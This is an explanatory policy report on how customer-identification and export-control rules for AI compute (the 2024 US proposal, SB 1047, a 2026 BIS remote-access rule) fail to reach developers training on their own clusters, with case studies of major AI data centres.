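# AI training on company-owned clusters: what cloud customer identification misses and how it could be covered

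## Background: how large models are trained and what customer identification is for

Customer identification is a legal duty on a company to establish and record who its customers are. Banks have had this duty for decades, and most people have encountered it when opening an account. In 2021 a US executive order called for a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power over the internet, at first to counter hackers. From 2023 researchers argued for also using it to identify who is training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers of these models need enormous amounts of computing power and often rent it, so a government could get this information from the fairly small number of companies that supply the machines.

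Customer identification doesn't cover a developer that trains on its own machines, because there is no outside customer to identify. The same is true when a company that rents out machines uses them to train its own models. How much this matters depends on what training a large model involves.

### Training runs and compute

Large AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers feed the network text, images or other data in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the network's predictions. A training run is this process from the first batch to the finished weights. Shorter rounds of further training usually follow, and then the company uses the model to answer users, which is called inference.

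According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), developers want large amounts of compute, or computing power, because basic measures of a model's performance improve smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size grow together. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

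Two units are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is a number of FLOP. The speed of a chip or a cluster is a number of FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The relation is that of distance to speed, and the calculation is hardly harder:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × time (seconds) × utilisation

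Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. *Estimation*, the method notes to Epoch AI's database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, for ninety days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation. The run would take about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would require about 160,000 H100s for ninety days at the same utilisation.

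Ninety days is a realistic length for a large training run. An Epoch AI staff member, commenting on the online post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, gave it as the upper end for large runs at the time, with Meta's Llama 3 as the example. Runs have since grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI. The institute expects developers to gain little from going beyond nine months, because better chips and methods become available during the run.

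The 20,000-chip run would take a single H100 some 4,900 years, so developers divide the work among many chips. Each chip takes a slice of the data or a part of the neural network, and the chips must combine their results before the next step, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one training run, and it usually sits in one place. But according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. The claim in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) that large runs require chips in the same location is therefore a little too strong now.

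A cluster of this size is easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and the builder must first obtain permits and a power supply. Most AI work is much smaller. The main stage of training *EngGPT2* (2026), a small language model with unusually full documentation, took about 235,000 chip-hours on at most 512 chips. The 20,000-chip run takes 43 million chip-hours on faster chips.

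A developer can get access to a cluster in three ways. It can buy the chips and run them in a data centre it controls, which gives it full command of the hardware but ties up a lot of money. It can rent them from a compute provider, a company that gives others access to computing hardware. Providers usually offer this as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer gets processing, storage and networks and runs whatever software it likes on them. Or it can have a partner build a cluster largely for its use. The partner then owns or operates the machines, and the developer uses most or all of them, often under a contract of several years.

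### The duty on banks

Customer identification comes from finance, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its design on the financial rules. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act, an American bank must identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, the people behind it. The bank must assess each customer's risk, examine risky customers more closely, and monitor accounts over time. It must also report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that collects and investigates the reports.

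This lets the state supervise a great many people cheaply, because the banks do most of the work and pay for it. Egan and Heim give the bureau's 2024 budget as $229 million, with funding for 350 staff, while they cite an industry estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

It also took a long time to start working. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored it until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers learned to split their deposits to keep each day's total under the $10,000 that triggered a report, a practice lawyers call structuring. Others hid behind shell companies.

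Throughout, the arrangement depended on the bank and the client being separate parties. The bank holds facts that a dishonest client would rather hide from the state, and it faces penalties if it helps to hide them. The scheme does not cover cash kept in a safe at home, because no bank is involved.

### Carrying the duty over to compute

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government put the same kind of duty on compute providers, for customers who use more than a set amount of compute. Their first concern was that US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting time on them. They also meant the scheme to serve domestic safety, by showing the government who was working on the most advanced AI.

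Their case rests largely on what providers already know and can already do. A provider bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it has rented out, so it can work out the total FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data. It can set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. It will seldom need them, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team months ahead, and customers tend to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. The provider can also end a customer's access at any moment, whereas an exported chip cannot be taken back. The burden would fall on only a handful of developers at the time of writing, and on a small number of large providers with the staff to handle it.

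This rests on a more general argument by Sastry and colleagues that compute is a good thing to regulate because of four properties. Large clusters are detectable, for the reasons of size and power already given. Compute is excludable, in that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy data or a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, chipmaking machines and fabrication. Heim and colleagues add that there are far fewer providers able to support the largest models than there are banks, which should make the providers easier to supervise.

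There are several objections to customer identification. A provider can ask what the compute is for but often cannot check the answer, and some cloud services use "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see what is running. Training and inference both keep thousands of chips busy, so heavy use alone may not distinguish them. A developer could split a run among several providers, as some bank customers split deposits to stay under reporting thresholds, and Egan and Heim concede that US antitrust law might make it harder for providers to share information. They also accept that some dangerous models are small enough to pass under any sensible threshold. Most of these objections concern how much a provider can find out about its customer, and better methods may help. A developer that trains on its own cluster poses a different problem because it has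 no provider to identify it.

### One run, twice

If the developer of the 20,000-chip, ninety-day run rents its chips, a scheme like the one above requires the provider to establish the developer's identity and real owners, keep records, track chip-hours, and report to the government if the developer fits a high-risk description. The developer must answer the provider's questions truthfully. The rules the US began drafting in 2023 are narrower because they cover only foreign customers.

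If the developer instead buys the same chips and installs them in its own building, training uses the same power and the same FLOP and produces the same model. But nobody is selling access to the chips, so there is no customer to identify, and customer identification puts no duty on anyone. The developer may well have separate obligations to the government under laws that apply to developers. Where a partner has built the cluster, the developer is a customer on paper, but identifying it is a formality because the partner signed a contract with it before construction began.

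Egan and Heim recognised this difficulty and suggested a broad reading of "compute provider" that could include large companies using their own compute. They noted that the US government would probably need new legal authority for it. Heim and colleagues argued more firmly that a company should not escape the duty by labelling its use internal or by failing to name itself as a customer. That aim seems right, but it changes the nature of the duty. A company learns nothing by identifying itself, so the duty becomes one of keeping records and giving them to the state, with no second party whose account could contradict the company's.

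### What a halt requires

The gap matters most to people who want governments to be able to stop or pause the training of the most capable models, by order or by agreement between states. The whole strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) relies on governments being able to monitor certain classes of compute and make sure that nobody is using them illicitly. The groundwork in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes compute thresholds, criteria for deciding which data centres need monitoring, and ways to monitor them through hardware or software.

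Officials who want to stop a training run have to know where the cluster is, who operates it, and whether the run has stopped. Location is the easiest of these to find out. Satellite images show most large data centres, although Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. If a run is spread over several clusters, officials have to find each one. The images do not show whose model is being trained inside. Customer identification helps when the chips are rented, because the provider's records connect the building to a name, but officials need some other record when the developer owns the chips.

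It is harder to check whether the operator has obeyed. A data centre that has stopped training may still draw full power, because the same chips can serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Power use and heat therefore don't show whether training has stopped. Someone has to see what kind of work the chips are doing, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how little access would be enough for that as an open research question. A cloud provider can at least look at a customer's chip-hours and network layout, and can cut off a customer that keeps training. A company that owns its chips would have to stop the training itself, even though it wants the model.

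Arms-control specialists use the term breakout time for the period a state would need to complete a forbidden activity once it decided to go ahead, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* applies the term to secret AI development. Breakout time gets shorter as clusters grow. By the training formula, a run that takes ninety days on 20,000 H100s would take about eleven on 160,000, if the larger cluster were equally efficient. Officials who start looking for the cluster only after issuing the order could easily be too late.

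## Testing what a customer identification rule reaches

Customer identification rules differ a good deal in whom they cover, and the differences usually lie in a few definitions near the start of the text. Four questions are enough to work out whether a rule applies to a particular training run:

1. Does someone offer a compute service?
2. Is there a customer distinct from the company that provides the service?
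3. Is that customer of the kind the rule covers, for example foreign, or from a listed country?
4. Is the amount of compute above the rule's threshold?

The duty applies only if the answer to every question is yes. Settling the questions about the service and the customer first saves work, because changing the covered nationalities or the threshold cannot bring in a company that has no customer.

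A ninety-day run on 160,000 H100s, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, makes a good test case because it is above every threshold discussed here.

### The US proposal of January 2024

In January 2021, President Trump signed executive order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack and gave them up before investigators could trace them. President Biden's executive order 14110 on AI, signed in October 2023, added a duty for providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. It separately called for reports from developers and from owners of large clusters. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out the parts of both orders that concerned providers.

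The proposal took its definition of an IaaS product from the 2021 order. The product had to be "offered to a consumer", provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and let the consumer run "software that is not predefined". The definition included free trials and whole physical machines reserved for one client, so it covered nearly every way of renting AI chips. A provider was any US person who offered such a product, and a customer was a person or company that contracted with the provider to open an account.

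A company that buys chips for its own researchers offers nothing to a consumer, so it is not a provider under these definitions. A hyperscaler (a company such as Google or Microsoft that runs very large data centres) would have been a provider for the machines it rents out, but its own research teams don't normally sign a contract with it to open an account. However, if a US hyperscaler's AI laboratory were a separate British company that rented from its parent, the parent might formally have had a foreign customer.

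Providers would have had to run a written customer identification programme and check whether each new customer, or anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or substantially controlled it, was foreign. If so, they would have had to collect and verify the name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. They would also have had to certify the programme to Commerce every year and ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. This part of the rule had no compute threshold, which makes sense for a measure against hackers, who may need only one small server.

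The compute threshold was part of the requirement to report training runs. A provider would have had fifteen days to tell Commerce about any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. Executive order 14110 had set an interim threshold for such models of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on a cluster in a single data centre able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The provider would have reported the customer's identity, the run's expected number of operations, its start and end dates, and the chips it used. The single-site condition was already a weakness, since a developer who spread a run over several sites might have stayed outside the definition.

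Under the proposal, if a French developer had rented the 160,000 H100s from an American provider, the provider would have had to identify the developer and report the run. If an American developer had rented the same chips, the provider would only have had to establish that the developer and its owners were American. If either developer had bought the chips, nobody would have had a duty, even if the French company had built its data centre in Virginia.

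The report would have given a name, a provider and a date to a government that wanted to halt a foreign developer's training run. The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict foreign accounts, but only for malicious cyber activity. But American companies trained most of the largest models in 2024, so reports on foreign developers would have missed most of the runs such a government would care about.

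Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked executive order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports. Executive order 13984, which Trump had issued himself, stayed in place, but it does not appear to have led to a final rule on customer identification either.

### Widening the duty to domestic customers: SB 1047

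California's legislature passed a broader version in August 2024. SB 1047 mainly concerned developers of large models, but one section put a duty on any person who "operates a computing cluster", which it defined as networked machines with a capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The duty applied "when a customer utilizes compute resources" sufficient to train a model covered by the bill, regardless of the customer's nationality. Broadly, this meant a model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

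The operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to repeat the check before each further use on that scale. It also had to log the customer's access and keep the records for seven years, and the state's attorney general could ask to see them. Finally, it had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources that a customer was using to train or run models. This last duty would have been more useful in a halt than all the record-keeping, because a company other than the developer would already have prepared to stop the run.

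So the American developer who rents 160,000 H100s, whom the federal proposal left alone, would have faced the full set of checks. The bill also covered a company running its own data centre, because it applied to whoever "operates" a cluster instead of whoever "offers" a service. But every check in the section was about a customer, so a developer that operated its own cluster would have had nothing to do under that section. It would still have had obligations elsewhere in the bill, including a duty to be able to shut down its own model, but the company that wanted the model would then have controlled the shutdown.

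Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, and the customer checks played little part in his reasons. SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted in 2025, does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

### Chips first, then renting: the November 2026 rule

For Chinese developers, the United States started by controlling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed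 that exports to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries have required a licence since November 2023, wherever the subsidiaries operate. BIS can still grant licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed how it reviews applications to export certain chips, and one condition concerned customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

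Export law dealt with goods, software and technology sent abroad, and a customer who logs in to a rented server in Malaysia receives none of these. BIS gave that advice in 2009 and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not state whether this included chips whose computing power would be rented to that entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and that data centres there served Chinese customers.

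*US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (The Business Times, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank Natixis, based on a think tank's figures, that compute rented abroad made up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026. Natixis also estimated that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in those four countries had links to China. The share would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The gap between these two shares suggests how little outsiders can learn about a data centre's customers without the operator's records.

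BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while BIS was still collecting comments. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to or for a company from a listed country.

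The rule's threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP". A chip's TPP, or total processing performance, is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, and the 160,000-chip cluster is some 210 times over it. Natixis expects the rule to cover almost any AI data centre that serves Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed exports of more than twice the threshold without a licence, though BIS never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it.

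This is a limit on capacity, whereas the 2024 proposal was based on the number of operations in a run. In ninety days at 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> in that proposal. An operator can apply a capacity limit on the first day without knowing what the customer is training. However, the limit doesn't depend on duration, so it covers a customer with 800 H100s for a week but not one with 700 for three years.

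**Linked data centres.** BIS counts capacity across sites if a network allows them to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. The definition would apparently not cover a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected providers, though the chips would be hard to use for one run without a connection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether an operator must add up the access of separate restricted customers. If it must, ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit, though each alone would be far below it.

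**Who counts as the customer.** The control applies to access "to or for" a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a listed country. BIS explains that the rule covers a data centre whose unrestricted customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Operators may therefore have to ask customers about their own customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some operators to need new contracts for this.

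BIS went further with the older restriction on exports "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now holds that the phrase always covered a company that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning one that used more than half of its compute. On this reading, a Malaysian operator that imported chips in 2024 and rented 60 per cent of the capacity to a Chinese company needed a licence at the time, and BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, which seems fair given the earlier advice. The one-half test is still useful as a rule, because under it BIS treats the main user of a cluster much as it would treat the buyer of the chips, even if another company bought them.

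**Suppliers' checks.** A company that sells chips to a foreign data centre must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether it looks for direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. The seller must keep records of these enquiries and, when it ships without a licence, warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need one, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This gives chip sellers a role like that of banks under the financial rules, but one step further up the supply chain. A data centre that serves only its owner can answer the seller's enquiries by saying that it has no customers.

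If an operator later starts to provide restricted access, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within the country, although they stay in the same racks under the same operator. This treatment brings a service under a law about goods, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips.

**Existing services.** Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to companies from listed countries before publication have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Filing an application by then isn't enough. BIS doesn't define "significant volume" at this point, although WilmerHale think it probably means the 12 million limit. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which presumably means losing access to new chips.

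No licence is needed if the customer uses the compute exclusively for a recommender system, which ranks or suggests products or content (on a shopping site, for example), and someone reports the arrangement to BIS. But providers often cannot check what their chips are doing, so a customer could switch the same chips to training a language model.

BIS may have gone beyond its powers. WilmerHale quotes its earlier view that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, and notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

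If the rule stands, it is the strongest of the three for stopping a run, because the government can refuse permission before the run begins. This power covers Chinese developers who rent abroad. The control on data centres does not apply when an American company trains its own model in its own data centre in Norway, because the company provides no access to anyone from a listed country. It is less clear whether the control applies when an American company trains on its own chips abroad and then sells use of the model to a Chinese firm. BIS's explanation mentions a data centre customer who provides models to such a firm. Here there is no such customer, though BIS might argue that the access is indirect.

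### What the monthly reports reveal

The rule does produce some information about American companies' clusters abroad, as a by-product of a measure against smuggling. Besides the control on data centres, BIS now requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to restricted buyers. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. In the five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to Legal 500, the report covers the items, their total processing performance (TPP), the parties and the destination.

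With these reports BIS can keep a running total for each American company in each of the five countries. If suppliers report deliveries of 2.5 billion TPP to one company in Malaysia over a year, BIS knows that the company has received the equivalent of 160,000 H100s there, and can work out the largest run they could support. The reports also come from the supplier rather than the owner. A company could leave chips out when declaring its own cluster, but to hide them the supplier would have to falsify its sales records as well. This partly makes up for the lack of a cloud provider, because a company that doesn't rent chips must still buy them from a supplier.

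But a list of deliveries doesn't include chips that arrived before the rule. BIS also can't tell from the items, TPP, parties and destination whether the owner has joined the chips into one cluster, uses them for training or for answering users' requests, or rents them out. If an American cloud company in Malaysia rented its whole capacity to an American developer, the supplier's report wouldn't have to name the developer. A cluster that a local partner builds for an American developer could be more visible, because the exemption also applies where the end user is American. Whether the report names the developer would then depend on whether a remote developer counts as the end user.

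The reports also cover only five countries, which BIS chose for their risk of diversion. That risk has little to do with where American companies train their models. This reporting duty doesn't apply to a delivery to an American company's data centre in Britain or Norway. It doesn't apply to a delivery to Texas either, because a sale within the United States isn't an export. Even with the exemption, an American operator in Malaysia needs a licence to rent more than 760 H100s to a Chinese company, since the control on data centres has no exception for American operators. President Trump has also spoken of restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but it is unclear what will come of that.

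### The nationality gap and the ownership gap

The customer rules leave two gaps. The nationality gap arises when a rule covers only foreign customers, or only those from listed countries. A legislature can close it by changing the definition of a covered customer, as California tried to do. The ownership gap arises when the developer uses its own chips, so there is no customer. A legislature can close it only by putting a duty on someone other than a compute provider, such as the cluster's owner or the chip seller.

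The two federal measures compare as follows for a run on 160,000 H100s.

| Developer and chips | January 2024 proposal, had it become final | November 2026 rule, with the existing chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| American, rented in the US | Provider establishes that the customer is American, no report | No duty |
| American, own chips in the US | No duty | No duty |
| American, own chips in Malaysia | No duty | Supplier reports new deliveries every month |
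| Chinese, rented in the US from an American provider | Provider identifies the customer and reports the run | Apparently no duty |
| Chinese, rented in Malaysia from a Malaysian provider | No duty, unless it resells an American service | Licence |
| Chinese, own chips in Malaysia | No duty | Licence |

The 2026 rule doesn't cover a Chinese developer that rents chips in the United States, because it is an export control and applies only to chips that leave the country. The 2024 proposal would have covered this customer, but it never took effect. An American provider can refuse to serve the developer, or the government could block the rental under other powers. But it is strange that a rule meant to keep Chinese developers away from American chips covers renting them in Kuala Lumpur but not in Virginia.

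The US government first controlled Chinese companies' ownership of chips, and three years later it closed the gap that let them rent chips instead. American companies at home have never faced a comparable control on ownership, so closing the renting gap for them, as SB 1047 would have done, would leave them free to train on chips they had bought. The export controls were meant to keep compute from a rival country, so they weren't aimed at American owners of American clusters. Anyone who wants to be able to halt all the largest training runs has to cover those owners too, and can't count on either the export controls or a rule like SB 1047's to provide even a list of the clusters.

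BIS's handling of changes of use suggests that a rule can work without a customer. BIS made the use of a chip the event that requires a licence, and it could in principle write a similar rule for any training run above a certain size on American chips abroad, whoever owned them. It could not do so for a cluster in Texas, because export law governs transfers within foreign countries but not within the United States. A domestic rule would need a new statute, or at least a different existing one.

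How many clusters have no outside customer depends on who builds them. Natixis found that companies build only 16 per cent of data centres in Southeast Asia for themselves, against 48 per cent in the United States. These figures cover all kinds of data centres, so they are a rough guide to AI clusters at best. Natixis classes the other 84 per cent in Southeast Asia as co-location, where a tenant puts its own servers in a building and the landlord supplies space and power. A customer identification rule for compute services would normally not apply to the landlord, and it would apply to the tenant only if the tenant rented its chips out to others.

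## Sorting the clusters by who owns, runs and uses them

Natixis's split between tenants and companies that build for themselves is too coarse for AI clusters, because one company may own the chips, another may own the building, and a third may do the training. Nearly all the large clusters of 2025 and 2026 fit one of five arrangements. A developer can train on a cluster it owns. A hyperscaler can train its own models on a fleet that it also rents out. A partner can build and run a cluster for one developer. A financing company can buy the chips or the site and lease them to the developer. Or the developer can rent capacity from a provider that serves many customers.

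| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who runs the machines | Who could switch them off | Four-question test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-owned cluster | Developer, sometimes with investors | Developer | Developer | Fails the first question, as nobody offers a service |
| In-house training | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Fails the second, as there is no separate customer |
| Partner-built cluster | Partner, though a landlord may own the building | Partner runs the hardware, developer the software | Partner or developer | Passes the first two, then depends on nationality and threshold |
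| Leased cluster | Financing company, for the chips, the building or both | Developer, or a site operator it has hired | Whoever runs the site | Depends on whether the lease counts as a compute service |
| Ordinary rental | Provider | Provider runs the hardware, developer the software | Provider or developer | Passes the first two, then depends on nationality and threshold |

### Clusters that their owners use

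Until May 2026, the Colossus data centres near Memphis were the clearest example of a self-owned cluster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the first 100,000 Nvidia chips running there in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the two Colossus campuses at about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, converting other chips to H100s by comparing peak speeds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major developer, apart from those inside larger technology companies, that owned most of the compute it used, although outside investors had a share in some of its sites.

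SpaceX has since bought xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competing developer, for $1.25 billion a month. The chips did not move, but SpaceX now had a customer, so a rule like SB 1047's would have required SpaceX to check Anthropic's identity and to be able to cut off its access.

The agreement runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing SpaceX's prospectus). PitchBook (2026) describes the same clause. If SpaceX took Colossus 1 back, it would again be running its own cluster, with no customer to identify. By the training formula, the site's roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in ninety days, well above the largest run that Epoch AI lists. A record of who uses the site could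 therefore go out of date in the time one training run takes.

Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now ranks as the largest known AI data centre with about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, serves both its owner, SpaceX, and outside customers. SpaceXAI trains there with Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX has also bought, while Anthropic rents a part. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month, presumably at Colossus 2 because Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1. If a government ordered Anthropic or Google to stop a run there, it could ask SpaceX to enforce the order, but it would have no outside company to ask if the run were SpaceXAI's.

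Meta is a hyperscaler without a cloud division, so its data centres are closer to self-owned clusters than to Google's fleet. Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user of Prometheus, a site with about 770,000 H100-equivalents. Much of Meta's other hardware ranks posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory gets about half of the company's working chips, with a range from a third to four-fifths. Training runs can also be much smaller than a company's largest cluster. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

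Google is the main case of in-house training on a fleet that also serves customers. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks about 3.4 million were installed and working. Three-quarters of the fleet was tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs itself. Its chief financial officer has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini models, so not all of it was rented hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used about 46 per cent of the working fleet, with a range of 32 to 67 per cent.

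Google is a compute provider whose customers include Anthropic and Meta. Under a rule that covered every customer, Google would have to identify Anthropic, and SpaceX would have to identify Google, but nobody would have to identify DeepMind when it trains on Google's own TPUs.

### Clusters that partners build

Amazon built a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic as part of its Project Rainier programme. At the end of 2025 the site held about 700,000 Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. The figure is now about 818,000. Amazon owns and runs the machines and reserves the campus for training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

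Identifying Anthropic is a formality here, but Amazon's control over the machines could matter if a government ordered a halt. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. A halt might leave Anthropic paying for idle chips, which would give it a strong reason to resist. Amazon would have less to lose, provided that obeying the order did not count as a breach, so it would probably be more willing than Anthropic to switch the machines off.

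OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is part of Stargate, the company's programme of very large data centres. Crusoe, a developer, built the campus and leases it to Oracle, which provides computing to OpenAI. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and estimates the site's capacity at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, up from 250,000 at the end of 2025. OpenAI is Oracle's customer and would pass the first two questions of the test. Crusoe is only the landlord, so customer identification wouldn't normally cover it, though Crusoe could presumably cut the power.

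A partner may also keep part of a site for itself. Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, which has about 769,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's part is partner-built and Microsoft's is in-house, but the list doesn't show how the two companies divide the chips.

### Leased buildings and leased chips

The legal owner of a leased cluster may be a fund or a company that exists only to hold the assets. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will be an example. It has no working AI capacity yet, but Epoch AI expects it to draw 1,632 megawatts in 2028, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Under the financing Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, hold 80 per cent of a joint venture that owns the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, and Meta holds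 20 per cent. Meta leases the whole campus from the venture, initially for four years, and manages the property.

The venture rents out a building without any computing service, so Hyperion fails the first question, as a self-owned cluster does. Meta will still decide what runs there. A duty on "the owner of the data centre" would fall mostly on investors who play no part in training and wouldn't know which model Meta was working on.

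Anthropic has gone further and leases chips as well as buildings. A special-purpose company bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors, which traced the deal through company filings. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which $29 billion is guaranteed by Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google produce TPUs. Anthropic also has a twenty-year lease from TeraWulf, a data-centre company, for a campus of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, due in 2027 and 2028.

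These leases are why Anthropic owns so little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A list of its assets would therefore include almost none of its clusters.

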